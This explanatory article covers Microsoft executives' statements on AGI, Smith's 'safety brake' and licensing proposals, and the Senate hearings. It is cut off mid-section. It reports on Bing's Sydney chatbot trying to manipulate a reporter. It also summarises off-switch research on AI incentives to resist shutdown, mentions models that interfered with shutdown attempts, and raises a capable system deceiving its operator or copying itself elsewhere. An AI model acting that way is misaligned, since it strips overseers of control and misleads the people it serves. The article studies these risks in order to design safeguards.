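# How Microsoft's chief executive and president have talked about AGI: economic growth, safety brakes and the OpenAI contract

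## Who speaks for Microsoft, and what they mean by AGI

Microsoft is an American software and cloud-computing company and, since 2019, a major investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Satya Nadella, its chairman and chief executive, and Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, have spent several years telling the public what to expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In 2023 Smith said AGI was years or decades away, and in early 2025 Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached it as "benchmark hacking" (a benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to score their systems). By the autumn of 2026 both men wanted an emergency brake on advanced AI.

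### The two executives

Nadella joined Microsoft in 1992 and became chief executive in February 2014. Just before that, he ran its Cloud and Enterprise group and led the company's move into renting out computing power over the internet, according to his official Microsoft biography, *Satya Nadella*. This background shows in how he talks about AI. Training a large model and running it for millions of users both take huge amounts of computing. In a February 2025 podcast interview, *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him where AI's value would end up. Nadella named the owners of giant data centres first and called the picture beyond them "a little fuzzy".

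Smith, a lawyer, joined Microsoft in 1993 from the firm Covington & Burling. He became general counsel in 2002 and spent the next decade settling the company's antitrust disputes with governments, according to the World Meteorological Organization's profile *Brad Smith*. He has been president since 2015 and vice chair since 2021. He leads roughly 2,000 business, legal and corporate-affairs staff, and The Conference Board's *Brad Smith* lists AI first among the public questions on which he represents the company. His proposals for AI rules therefore come from the person Microsoft pays to deal with governments. He also reports to Nadella, as ITPro noted in *Microsoft appoints Brad Smith as vice chair*, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

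Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the Microsoft AI division, is another prominent Microsoft speaker on AGI. Windows Central quoted him on methods with "the potential to exceed human performance at all tasks". His remit is narrower than those of Nadella, who answers for the whole company, and Smith, who answers for its dealings with governments.

### What Microsoft has riding on OpenAI

What Microsoft's chief executive and president say about AGI carries more weight than most executives' opinions because of what the company did with OpenAI. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, told Nadella "you're going to burn this billion dollars", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*. By February 2023 it had also made a $10 billion investment, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft then began adding AI features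 to Excel, Outlook and Word, so its decisions about what AI should do, and with how much supervision, affect people who have never sought out a chatbot. When Steve Inskeep (2023) interviewed Nadella for American public radio that December, in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, the company had 220,000 employees and was worth $2.75 trillion.

Microsoft also runs much of the computing behind OpenAI's models. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Edwards (2025) reported in *AI won't become a bubble*. Microsoft therefore earns money when people use OpenAI's models, in addition to owning a stake in the company. Its executives see more of the industry than almost any outsider, but they also have more reason than most to want it to keep growing.

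The agreements with OpenAI also made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether AGI had been reached. The software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces this link to July 2019, when OpenAI offered to license its "pre-AGI technologies", and concludes that it ended in April 2026. For most of the years in question, Nadella and Smith were therefore talking about an event that could have ended Microsoft's rights.

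### Ability, economic effect or contract

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the ones in use measure different things. The best known is about ability. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" means that nobody has to direct each step, and "outperform" means doing better than people, not just matching them. OpenAI did not list the work that counts, say whether the humans in the comparison are average workers or the best in their trade, or name anyone to do the judging, so two honest people can examine the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

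Another approach looks at the economy instead of the AI system. Nadella told Patel that if intelligence really becomes abundant, the first thing anyone should observe is faster economic growth. He offered this as a better thing to watch than AGI, not as a definition of it, but it answers the same practical question of how to tell when the great change has come.

AGI is also a contract term, and in that sense it means whatever the parties have agreed it means. When companies tie money to an event, they need a way to settle whether it has happened, and the Charter's wording is too vague for that. According to Willison, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed at one point to define AGI as systems able to generate a certain total profit, about $100 billion, and they later assigned an expert panel to check any declaration that AGI had been reached.

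A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that beats most professionals at most paid work, but courts, hospitals and insurers take fifteen years to let it do anything on its own. It would be AGI by the Charter's definition as soon as it worked, but the growth figures might barely move for a decade. Now suppose a different system is mediocre at most jobs but so good at selling advertising that it can earn $100 billion. It could meet the reported profit threshold without meeting the Charter's definition.

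A yes or no answer about AGI means little until the speaker's definition is clear, as Nadella's remarks show. In early 2026 *Forbes* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had basically built AGI, a remark he later called "spiritual" and not literal. Nadella told the magazine, according to Gizmodo, "I don't think we are anywhere close", and added that he and Altman could not bring AGI about by declaring it. In November 2026 Nadella described himself as "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who has come to take AGI seriously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), a digest of a report by the technology site The Verge, includes the full remark, which is narrower than the headline. He said he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" there is a question of how to organise society around AGI.

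Some of that may be a change of mind, since AI improved a great deal between the two remarks. But the remarks are consistent, because a person can think that no existing model meets the ability definition and still believe the economy must prepare for one that does.

His answers to Patel in 2025 contain a subtler version of the same thing. Patel asked whether a system would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella replied that cognitive labour "is not a static thing". He said today's cognitive labour could probably be automated, and people would then move on to something new, such as reviewing the few drafts that an AI agent had picked out of their email. When Patel asked whether AI would learn to do that too, Nadella said it might, but "there will be a third thing".

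OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves open whether the list of "most economically valuable work" is fixed. If it means the work people did in 2025, Nadella had conceded something close to AGI. If the list grows each time a machine masters an item, AGI may never arrive, however capable machines become. Nadella's definition in effect lets the list grow, which makes AGI very hard to reach for reasons that have little to do with technology. He may be right that new work will appear, as it has after earlier inventions. His argument is weaker where it assumes that people will remain better than machines at the new work. He supported that assumption with history, but no earlier invention was the kind of machine Patel was asking about.

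Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is a higher bar than AGI. Speakers often blur the two. In November 2023 Smith described "this so-called AGI, where computers are more powerful than people" (Reuters, republished by Carrier Management, 2023). That sounds closer to superintelligence than to the Charter's definition. The difference matters for judging his forecast, because it is safer to call AGI distant if the bar for it is higher. Others use "superintelligence" for machines that already exist or soon will. Taylor (2023), in *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*, wrote that Smith wanted humans to stay in control of "superintelligent machines", though nobody had built one at the time.

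Nadella was considering the larger idea before most chief executives were. In a 2017 book, two years before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, he wrote that people might be "birthing a new species" whose intelligence could have no upper limit. When Patel read him the line in 2025, he did not expand on it. He said that trust had to come first and that the law would have to establish who is liable when people hand authority to a machine.

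### Alignment and the odds of catastrophe

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. In a well-known alignment failure in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, tried to get a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Patel raised the episode with Nadella and called it charming, given how little the system could do, but he worried about the same kind of failure in agents that work for weeks with little supervision.

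Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. This could happen through misalignment, where a capable system pursues something nobody wanted and people cannot stop it. It could also happen through deliberate misuse. Aligning a system to its user does not help with misuse, because a system that faithfully serves its user will also help a murderer. In August 2023, Smith called AI "a tool and a weapon", which fits misuse better than a machine with its own aims.

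Some leaders and researchers at AI companies state their p(doom), a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, as a percentage. Few people outside the field had heard of this practice until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a widely read post. Millions then learned that insiders put the odds at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These figures are personal judgments, and there is no scientific way to calculate them, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. People also define "doom" differently. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both say 10% may be afraid of different events.

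Neither Nadella nor Smith appears to have put a number on the existential risk from AI. Smith came nearest in late November 2023, in an interview with The Canadian Press, *AI won't pose immediate existential threat but 'safety brakes' needed*. "We don't see any risk in the coming years, over the next decade", he said of an existential threat from AI. Taken literally, that is a probability of zero until about 2033. He immediately urged solving the problem before it arrives, so he evidently thought it could arrive eventually. The same month, he said there was "absolutely no probability" of AGI within 12 months, but that forecast didn't cover what would happen after AGI arrived.

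Nadella has been vaguer, and his remarks can't be converted into a percentage. Early in 2023 CBS asked him whether AI was leading to a better future or a bleaker one, and he answered "It's utopia". Fortune set this beside Altman's statement a month earlier that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". In December 2023 Inskeep asked whether the near-religious fervour of some AI developers might lead everyone astray. Nadella talked about the world's low economic growth and the need to deploy AI safely, saying that a company that breaks things will not have a business. In February 2025 he said that an AI "takeoff", a rapid escape of AI capabilities beyond human control, "may be a real problem", though he expected the courts to become the real problem first.

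Their silence on the number proves little by itself. The head of a listed company has to consider shareholders and lawyers, and it is defensible not to quote odds that nobody can calculate. Smith also dislikes dramatic forecasts. Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he attacked technology leaders for grandiose warnings and said "Nobody knows for sure, but let's not panic", though he was talking about employment.

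Their view of catastrophe therefore has to be inferred from what they predict, what they propose, and which dangers they don't mention when an interviewer gives them the chance. The proposals are probably the best guide, because safety brakes cost money and a company has little reason to ask for one that it expects never to use. But they are imperfect evidence, because a company can also propose a mild rule in the hope of avoiding a harsher one.

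### The main statements in order

- May 2023: Smith proposes "safety brakes", a required means for people to slow, stop or take over an AI system, for AI that runs critical infrastructure.
- November 2023: Smith rules out AGI within 12 months and sees no existential threat from AI over the next decade.
- February 2025: Nadella calls self-declared AGI milestones "benchmark hacking" and proposes economic growth as the real test.
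- September 2026: Nadella replies to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. He backs deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, and says that superintelligence must stay under human control, as Compton (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*.
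- 12–13 October 2026: Smith calls for global rules that include an emergency brake, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. He then urges industry and governments to "act with urgency" on safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026).
- 13 October 2026: Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) carries Nadella's own call for a brake, with his warning that organisations deploying advanced AI should not simply rely on assurances from its makers.
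- November 2026: Nadella describes himself as "AGI-pilled" about the economy.
- By December 2026: Nadella is calling alignment "elusive".

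## May 2023: Smith proposes safety brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure

Smith proposed safety brakes in Washington on 25 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared and a week after Sam Altman had asked Congress to license the most powerful AI models. The idea is one part of Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper with a foreword by Smith, who called it a blueprint. It has five points:

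1. Build on existing government safety work, above all the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished four months earlier.
2. Require safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, the water system and city traffic.
3. Write laws that follow the layers of the technology, with licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them.
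4. Make AI more transparent, and give universities and non-profits access to the computing they need to study it.
5. Set up partnerships between governments and companies to deal with the social problems that AI brings.

Microsoft later took the plan abroad: Microsoft's *Governing AI*, in its edition for the United Kingdom, also carries a five-point blueprint.

### How the brake would work

Smith based the idea on safety features in older machines. In the 1850s people were wary of elevators, which were metal boxes hung from a cable. At the New York World's Fair in 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis rode a platform into the air and cut its cable in front of the crowd, and a brake caught it. Building codes later required such brakes. Microsoft also cited circuit breakers, high-speed trains, collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, and school buses, which have both an emergency brake and a driver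 trained to use it. Its lesson was to work out when a new product could run out of control, fit something that can slow or stop it, and make sure the right people will use it quickly.

The elevator comparison makes the proposal look a little better than it is. An elevator brake responds to one clear event, the loss of the cable, and stopping the elevator makes it safe. It is harder to tell when a complex AI system has started to go wrong, and stopping some systems is dangerous.

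The government would first decide which AI systems need a brake. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already lists 16 critical sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services, but a system used in one of them would not automatically need a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with AI systems that make decisions affecting large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, run with at least some autonomy, and could cause large-scale harm. It joined these criteria with "and", so a system would apparently have to meet all of them, which a power company's customer-service chatbot would not.

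Developers would then have to design the brake into the system. The system would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or shut down when it behaves in unintended ways. Microsoft left the form of the brake open, since a traffic system and a water system need different ones. It was also inconsistent about who must build in the brake, which would matter a great deal in a lawsuit after an accident. Smith's foreword gives this duty to the systems' operators, while the detailed chapter gives it to the developers.

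Operators, the organisations that deploy the system, have to test it in the setting where they plan to use it and keep monitoring it afterwards. Microsoft wrote that it should be "provable" that people can remain in control at all times. Taken literally, that standard was impossible to meet for a model like GPT-4, since Microsoft admitted in the same paper that developers had sometimes learned the limits of their models' abilities only by releasing them to users.

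Finally, the AI system may run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator must have a separate way to intervene if the controls in the application fail. A utility could qualify for a licence with its own data centre, so the licence holder need not be a large cloud company. In *Governing AI*, a podcast recording of his launch speech, Smith gave the example of a power company, which should be able to slow the model down or turn it off, and said the data centre should have a second ability to do the same.

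### An AI system balancing the grid

A power company might want an AI system to balance its electricity grid. To keep supply and demand matched from moment to moment, the system would decide which power stations to turn up, when to draw on batteries and, in an emergency, which districts to disconnect. It would meet all of Microsoft's criteria because it would act on its own, it would control physical equipment and its mistakes could black out a region.

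Before launch, the regulator puts this kind of system on the high-risk list. The developer supplies a way to detect abnormal behaviour, perhaps an alarm for commands outside limits set by engineers, and a control that disconnects the AI from the grid. The power company tests the system in simulated storms and equipment failures, trains its control-room staff, and proves to the regulator that they can use the brake. It also chooses a licensed data centre, whose operator prepares its own way to cut the system off.

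Once the system is running, the power company monitors it and repeats the tests from time to time, because both the software and the grid will change. The data-centre operator protects the computers against intruders and keeps its own brake working.

Then, one hot evening, the system starts cutting power to a district to protect a transformer that is in no danger. If the design works, the software recognises the commands as abnormal and disengages by itself. If it doesn't, the control-room staff slow the system or switch it off. If their controls fail too, they call the data centre, where staff stop the model from outside.

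At that point somebody still has to balance the grid, which cannot pause while engineers look for the fault. A workable brake therefore needs a fallback, either older control software or people who have kept in practice and can take over within seconds. Microsoft mentioned resilience in general terms but did not make a fallback one of its steps. It also did not say who can overrule whom. The data-centre operator can monitor its computers but probably not the temperature of a transformer, so if it acts alone it might stop a system that is working properly. A regulator would have to settle both matters before the first launch so that nobody has to argue about them during a blackout.

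### Licences, a new agency and the Senate

The grid system would probably be built on a general model that thousands of other customers use, and Microsoft wanted separate rules for that model. Microsoft divided the industry into applications, models and data centres. It thought existing law would often be enough for applications. For example, a bank that discriminates when it grants mortgages breaks the law whether or not a machine made the decision. Microsoft wanted new laws, licences and a new regulator for "highly capable" models and the data centres where they run, and it endorsed Altman's call for licensing.

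To get a licence, a developer might have to tell the regulator about large training runs in advance, look for dangerous capabilities, and let outside experts test the model before release. Monitoring would continue after release. Data-centre operators would have to secure their sites and, for sensitive uses, know who their customers were. They might also report any computing job large enough to look like the training of a powerful model.

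It is difficult to decide which models the scheme should cover. Regulators can measure the amount of computing used in training, but Microsoft expected this measure to become less useful as better algorithms got more out of the same machines. It preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is harder to define. It suggested starting with computing and switching to capabilities soon after, which is reasonable but postpones the hardest part of the scheme.

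Smith took the plan to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September 2023. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had just released a framework for an AI law, with licences for high-risk development, an independent oversight body and legal liability for AI companies. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith called the framework a strong and positive step and supported its licensing regime. He conceded that relatively few AI systems yet had the kind of control over critical systems that would require brakes, but he wanted the rules written before such AI became common.

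Under questioning at the hearing, Smith gave details that the blueprint had left vague. Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the company that trains a model, the one that sells it or the one that uses it would need a licence. Smith answered that it should mostly be "a license to deploy", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He compared it to aviation, where Boeing must get a new aircraft certified before United Airlines can fly it. By the same logic, OpenAI would need approval before it offered a new model to Microsoft. During training, the developer might only have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended. That is a lighter requirement than the blueprint's licence "to develop or deploy".

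Ossoff also asked about smaller models, and Smith described a worse problem than the senator had. He imagined an academic building an open-source model that does four things well, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4. It would need fewer chips and less data, but someone could use it to create the next virus to spread around the world. Smith called this a conundrum and said Microsoft was trying to build protections into its data centres so that open models could run there safely.

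Ossoff then asked how any of this could work without international law, since a dangerous model is easy to move once someone has trained it. Smith answered that governments would have to coordinate, probably starting with like-minded ones, and that banks' duty to know their customers had done a lot of good without being perfect. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, then told the Senate Judiciary Committee that even very large models fit on a big USB drive and that people can train them anywhere in the world. He concluded that governments could regulate the use of models but would struggle to regulate their creation. This is a serious problem for Smith's second layer, because a brake in a licensed data centre works only on a model that stays there, and a thief or a hostile government has no reason to rent space from a licence holder.

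### Does licensing protect Microsoft?

Critics of licensing suspect that large companies ask for rules because small ones cannot afford to follow them. On the day of the launch, GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, observed that Microsoft's approach "creates natural barriers" that could shield established companies from competition. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, a number few rivals could match.

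In his launch speech, Smith admitted that Microsoft fits in at every layer of the plan, but said it would be a huge mistake to conclude that the plan was only about big companies. He said start-ups would write applications, many people would create models, and any company could run its own data centre. When GeekWire raised the same concern after the Senate hearing, in *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, he agreed that the issue was critical and said that a licensing system open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards". He proposed requiring licences only for the most powerful and risky uses and thinking carefully about how onerous they should be.

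This reply is more convincing for models than for data centres. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can also pay for safety testing, so a licence required only for such models would add little to the existing barrier. Data centres are different because Microsoft rents them out. A utility that now runs its control software in its own building would have to get a licence or move the system to a company that has one, and Microsoft would be an obvious choice. Smith didn't estimate what a licence would cost, so nobody could check his assurance that smaller firms would manage. These objections don't refute the safety case for licensing, but they do mean that an independent agency should write the requirements and consult the big cloud companies as only one group among several.

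Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned the same hearing against doing too little. He said that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary half measures that could give lawmakers the illusion of having done enough, and he wanted Congress to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. Smith said that half measures weren't good enough, and that licensing was indispensable in high-risk cases but could not address everything. Hartzog wanted to prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing and several other uses, but Smith did not propose banning any kind of AI system.

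### What the brake does not cover

The brake is for AI that controls infrastructure, but many of the dangers people worry about come from AI that controls nothing physical. A model that writes code would fall outside Microsoft's suggested criteria because it has no physical output. Its code could still end up in the software that runs a power grid, where an error or hidden flaw could cause damage long after the model wrote it. The utility could switch off the faulty software if it noticed in time, but no one would have been required to fit a brake to the model.

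Research is a harder case because a model that helps design a dangerous virus does its harm through the person who follows its advice, and turning the model off afterwards does not take back the knowledge. Here Microsoft's plan relies on the licence, with its tests for dangerous capabilities before release. That is the right kind of tool, since the harm has to be prevented in advance. But a licence to deploy does little to control a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, for instance to develop the next model. The regulator would learn from advance notice of training runs that such a model existed, but the notice would not give anyone the means to stop it.

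Persuasion came up at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing because of the Sydney episode. Hawley asked why anyone should trust Bing's chatbot with 13-year-olds. Smith said Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. He added that a filter recognises dangerous requests and that instructions steer the model's answers. Hawley objected that this meant learning from failures after they had happened. He had a point, because a quick repair is fine after an embarrassing conversation but no help if the first failure is a catastrophe.

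Smith's 2023 proposal was sensible, but it was narrower than his stated goal of keeping AI under human control. Putting emergency brakes on low-risk software such as spelling checkers would waste money, and the power grid is a good place to begin. But the brake would keep only a small class of systems under human control. By autumn 2026, Smith was asking for an emergency brake as part of global rules on AI.

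Lawmakers have considered both the narrow version and a broader one. Microsoft tied its own plan most closely to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which Smith said in his testimony recognised the critical role of safety brakes. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023 and Smith guessed that some might start to move in 2024, but Congress did not pass the framework in either year. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is close to Smith's idea. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, human overseers must be able to interrupt such systems with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. California's legislature went further the same year with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, whatever customers used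 them for, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Would the system let people stop it?

All of these proposals depend on the brake working when someone uses it. Microsoft itself asked whether AI more capable than people could work around the brake or predict how its operators would respond. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade oversight and become hard to shut down, and had found that they lacked it. Those results were useful in 2023, but tests of much weaker systems can't show whether AI more capable than people could evade a brake. Microsoft more or less accepted this, since it also called for continued testing and for the licensing of powerful models.

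It matters both whether a system can resist shutdown and whether resisting would help it do its job. A machine does not need a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid shutdown, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once it has been switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), by Russell and three co-authors, presents a small mathematical model of the problem. In the model, a robot is considering an action. It can act, bypassing its human overseer, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

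To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the system running the grid is deciding whether to disconnect a district. It estimates a 70% chance that this would benefit the public by 10 points and a 30% chance that it would harm them by 20. Switching itself off has a value of zero.

- If it acts at once, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point.
- If it waits, and the operator always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the operator blocks the bad one. It can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points.

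Waiting is much better because the operator has information the system lacks. A system that reasons this way has an incentive to keep its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

The conclusion changes if the system is sure that the action is worth 10 points. Waiting for a perfect operator also yields 10, so the system loses nothing by waiting. But if the operator wrongly stops one good action in ten, waiting yields only 9, and the system has a reason to get around the operator. For the uncertain system, waiting is still better at much higher rates of human error. If its operator makes the wrong call 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 5.7 points and acting is worth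 1. Waiting remains the better choice until the operator is wrong about 46% of the time.

The paper gives a formula for the advantage of waiting, σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), which applies when the robot's beliefs about the value of an action follow a bell curve and the human's choices depend smoothly on that value. The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty (σ², the variance of its beliefs) by a measure of how closely the human's decisions track the action's true value. The second multiplies the size of the robot's best estimate (|μ|) by the chance that the human will overrule it. So a robot has more reason to accept the off switch when it is less certain and its overseer is more competent, and less reason when it is confident that a lot is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the main point with a different model, in which a robot must be uncertain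 to leave its off switch alone if the human is imperfectly rational.

Designers cannot just make every system as uncertain as possible. In the paper, a robot with too little confidence in its own judgement is safe to correct but not very useful. This problem grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a grid controller has a great many. Deference is also not always right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

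The result also depends on the robot aiming for what is good for the human and treating the off switch as information about that. Suppose an engineer instead gives the grid system a fixed target, such as the cheapest possible electricity. An operator's intervention would then give the system no information about its goal, and waiting for one couldn't improve its score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise says that the off-switch argument fails for an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention.

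Even a well-meaning system can have reason not to wait for approval if it knows things that its operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. One kind of mismatch crashes the computer, and the other does almost no harm. If the assistant always asks first, their expected payoff is 1. If it runs the less dangerous code without asking and checks only about the other kind, their expected payoff is 1.75. The best policy is therefore for the assistant to sometimes act without giving the user a chance to switch it off, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

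A grid operator would often be in the user's position, since the AI would be reading thousands of sensors that nobody in the control room has time to look at. In theory, if the AI can share all its information, the human can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited channel of communication can make the AI defer less often. A dashboard with a few summary figures might therefore not be enough, so Microsoft's requirement for good interface design also matters to the safety brake.

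*The Veto Variable* attributes a more hopeful argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Developers can reward a model for deferring to people and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, and this training may produce a stable habit of accepting correction, regardless of the arithmetic in the off-switch game. This is plausible, and closer to how companies build language models, which do not come with an explicit goal and a list of probabilities. The game is most useful for identifying dangerous incentives, and can't predict what any particular model will do. Still, in later experiments some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so developers cannot assume that a model will have this habit.

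*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the full requirement for a good brake: people can safely turn the system off, the system neither blocks the shutdown mechanism nor tries to trigger it, and it does its job well the rest of the time. Microsoft's steps deal mainly with the first part. Its second layer also helps if the system resists, because a data-centre operator can cut the power without the software's cooperation. But that protection depends on how well the operator is separated from the software, and a capable system with internet access might deceive the operator or copy itself elsewhere first. Before letting such a system run a grid, a regulator would want to see tests of what the system does when it learns that someone is about to switch it off.

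## November 2023: Smith rules out superintelligence within a year

On 30 November 2023, six months after he launched the safety-brake plan, Smith told reporters in London that there was no chance of AGI in the next 12 months. OpenAI had just dismissed and rehired its chief executive, and some people suspected that a dangerous discovery had led to the dismissal.

### Altman's removal and the Q* report

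OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. Its only explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, according to the BBC's *OpenAI chaos not about AI safety, says Microsoft boss*. Microsoft offered him a job leading a new AI research team, and more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to follow him there. Within a week he was chief executive again, with a new board.

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) gave a more alarming account of the dismissal. Two anonymous sources said several researchers had written to the board beforehand, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources described the letter as one of a longer list of grievances. The discovery reportedly came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some people at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough toward AGI.

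With a great deal of computing power, Q* solved maths problems, though only at the level of grade-school pupils. This excited researchers because a maths problem has one right answer, while language models write by predicting the next word and can answer the same question differently each time. A model that reliably found the right answer might be reasoning in a way that would eventually help with scientific research.

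The evidence for the letter was thin. Reuters had not seen it and could not verify what Q* could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter. In The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking also denied it and said it wasn't clear that anyone had written one. However, one of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and a letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson replied that the message had only alerted staff to news stories, without commenting on whether they were accurate.

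Q* was probably a real project, though the letter may never have existed. The project also mattered more than its school-level maths suggested. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which came out in September 2024, reportedly grew out of it.

### What Smith told reporters

Smith was in London to announce that Microsoft would spend £2.5 billion on British data centres over three years. It was the company's largest single investment in the country, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's $3.2 billion UK investment to drive AI growth* (2023). OpenAI's models would be one of the main reasons to build data centres, so this was a bad time to express doubts about OpenAI. Smith told the BBC that the partnership was "as strong as ever".

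When reporters asked whether a discovery like Q* had contributed to Altman's removal, Smith said the board's disagreement "wasn't fundamentally about a concern like that". He may well have been right, but Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman, so his account was second-hand.

Smith then said there was "absolutely no probability" of AGI within 12 months and that it would take "years, if not many decades", Coulter reported for Reuters in *Microsoft president says no chance of super-intelligent AI soon*. Smith added, "I still think the time to focus on safety is now".

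Smith didn't quite answer the Q* story with this forecast. Reuters' sources had said that some researchers saw a possible breakthrough on the way to AGI and thought it dangerous, not that AGI would arrive within a year. The researchers could be right even if AGI were ten years off.

### No chance within 12 months

Smith gave his prediction a time limit, so anyone could check it. Few executives do this when they talk about AGI. The year ended on 30 November 2024, and he was right. The best public models that month wrote good code and solved hard exam problems, but none could do an ordinary office job unsupervised for a month.

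Smith used his terms loosely, but that hardly affects whether his prediction came true. The headline on Coulter's report was about "super-intelligent AI", although Smith had talked about AGI. Reuters had itself treated the two as the same a week earlier, when an early version of its story on Q* defined AGI as AI systems "smarter than humans". A later version replaced this with OpenAI's definition about economically valuable work. No AI system met either definition, or Smith's own, by November 2024.

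"Absolutely no probability" is harder to justify. Someone who calls an event unlikely might mean 1% or 10% and can revise that estimate when new evidence comes in, but a probability of zero, taken literally, can never change. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within a year a 1% chance, then sees a laboratory result that is 100 times as likely if AGI is near as it would be otherwise. The odds go from 1:99 to 100:99, a probability of about 50%. A forecaster who started at zero would still be at zero, since multiplying zero odds by 100 gives zero.

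The difference also matters for planning. A government would waste money preparing for AGI this year if there were no chance of it arriving this year. But it would be reckless to have no plan if the chance were 1% and the result could be as bad as some of the field's leading researchers fear.

Smith was right, but that doesn't show that zero was the right probability. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Smith scores 0, a forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0004, and a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, so the result of a single year barely distinguishes them.

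Smith was talking to reporters, and people often say "no chance" when they mean a very small one. Some of the press understood him that way. Dixit (2023), in *‘What we need is safety brakes’*, summarised the forecast as "highly improbable", which is more defensible than what Smith said.

Neither Coulter nor the BBC reported any evidence that Smith gave for his forecast, such as abilities that AI still lacked or reasons nobody could supply them within a year. But Microsoft provided much of OpenAI's computing, and Microsoft researchers had tested GPT-4 in 2022, months before its public release. Training a frontier model and preparing it for release takes many months, so a close partner can know roughly what is coming over the next year. Smith's 12-month forecast therefore carries some weight even without stated reasons, though he could have learned very little about 2035 from Microsoft's access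 to OpenAI's work. He was also not a neutral source, since Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it reasons to want AGI to be far away.

### "Years, if not many decades"

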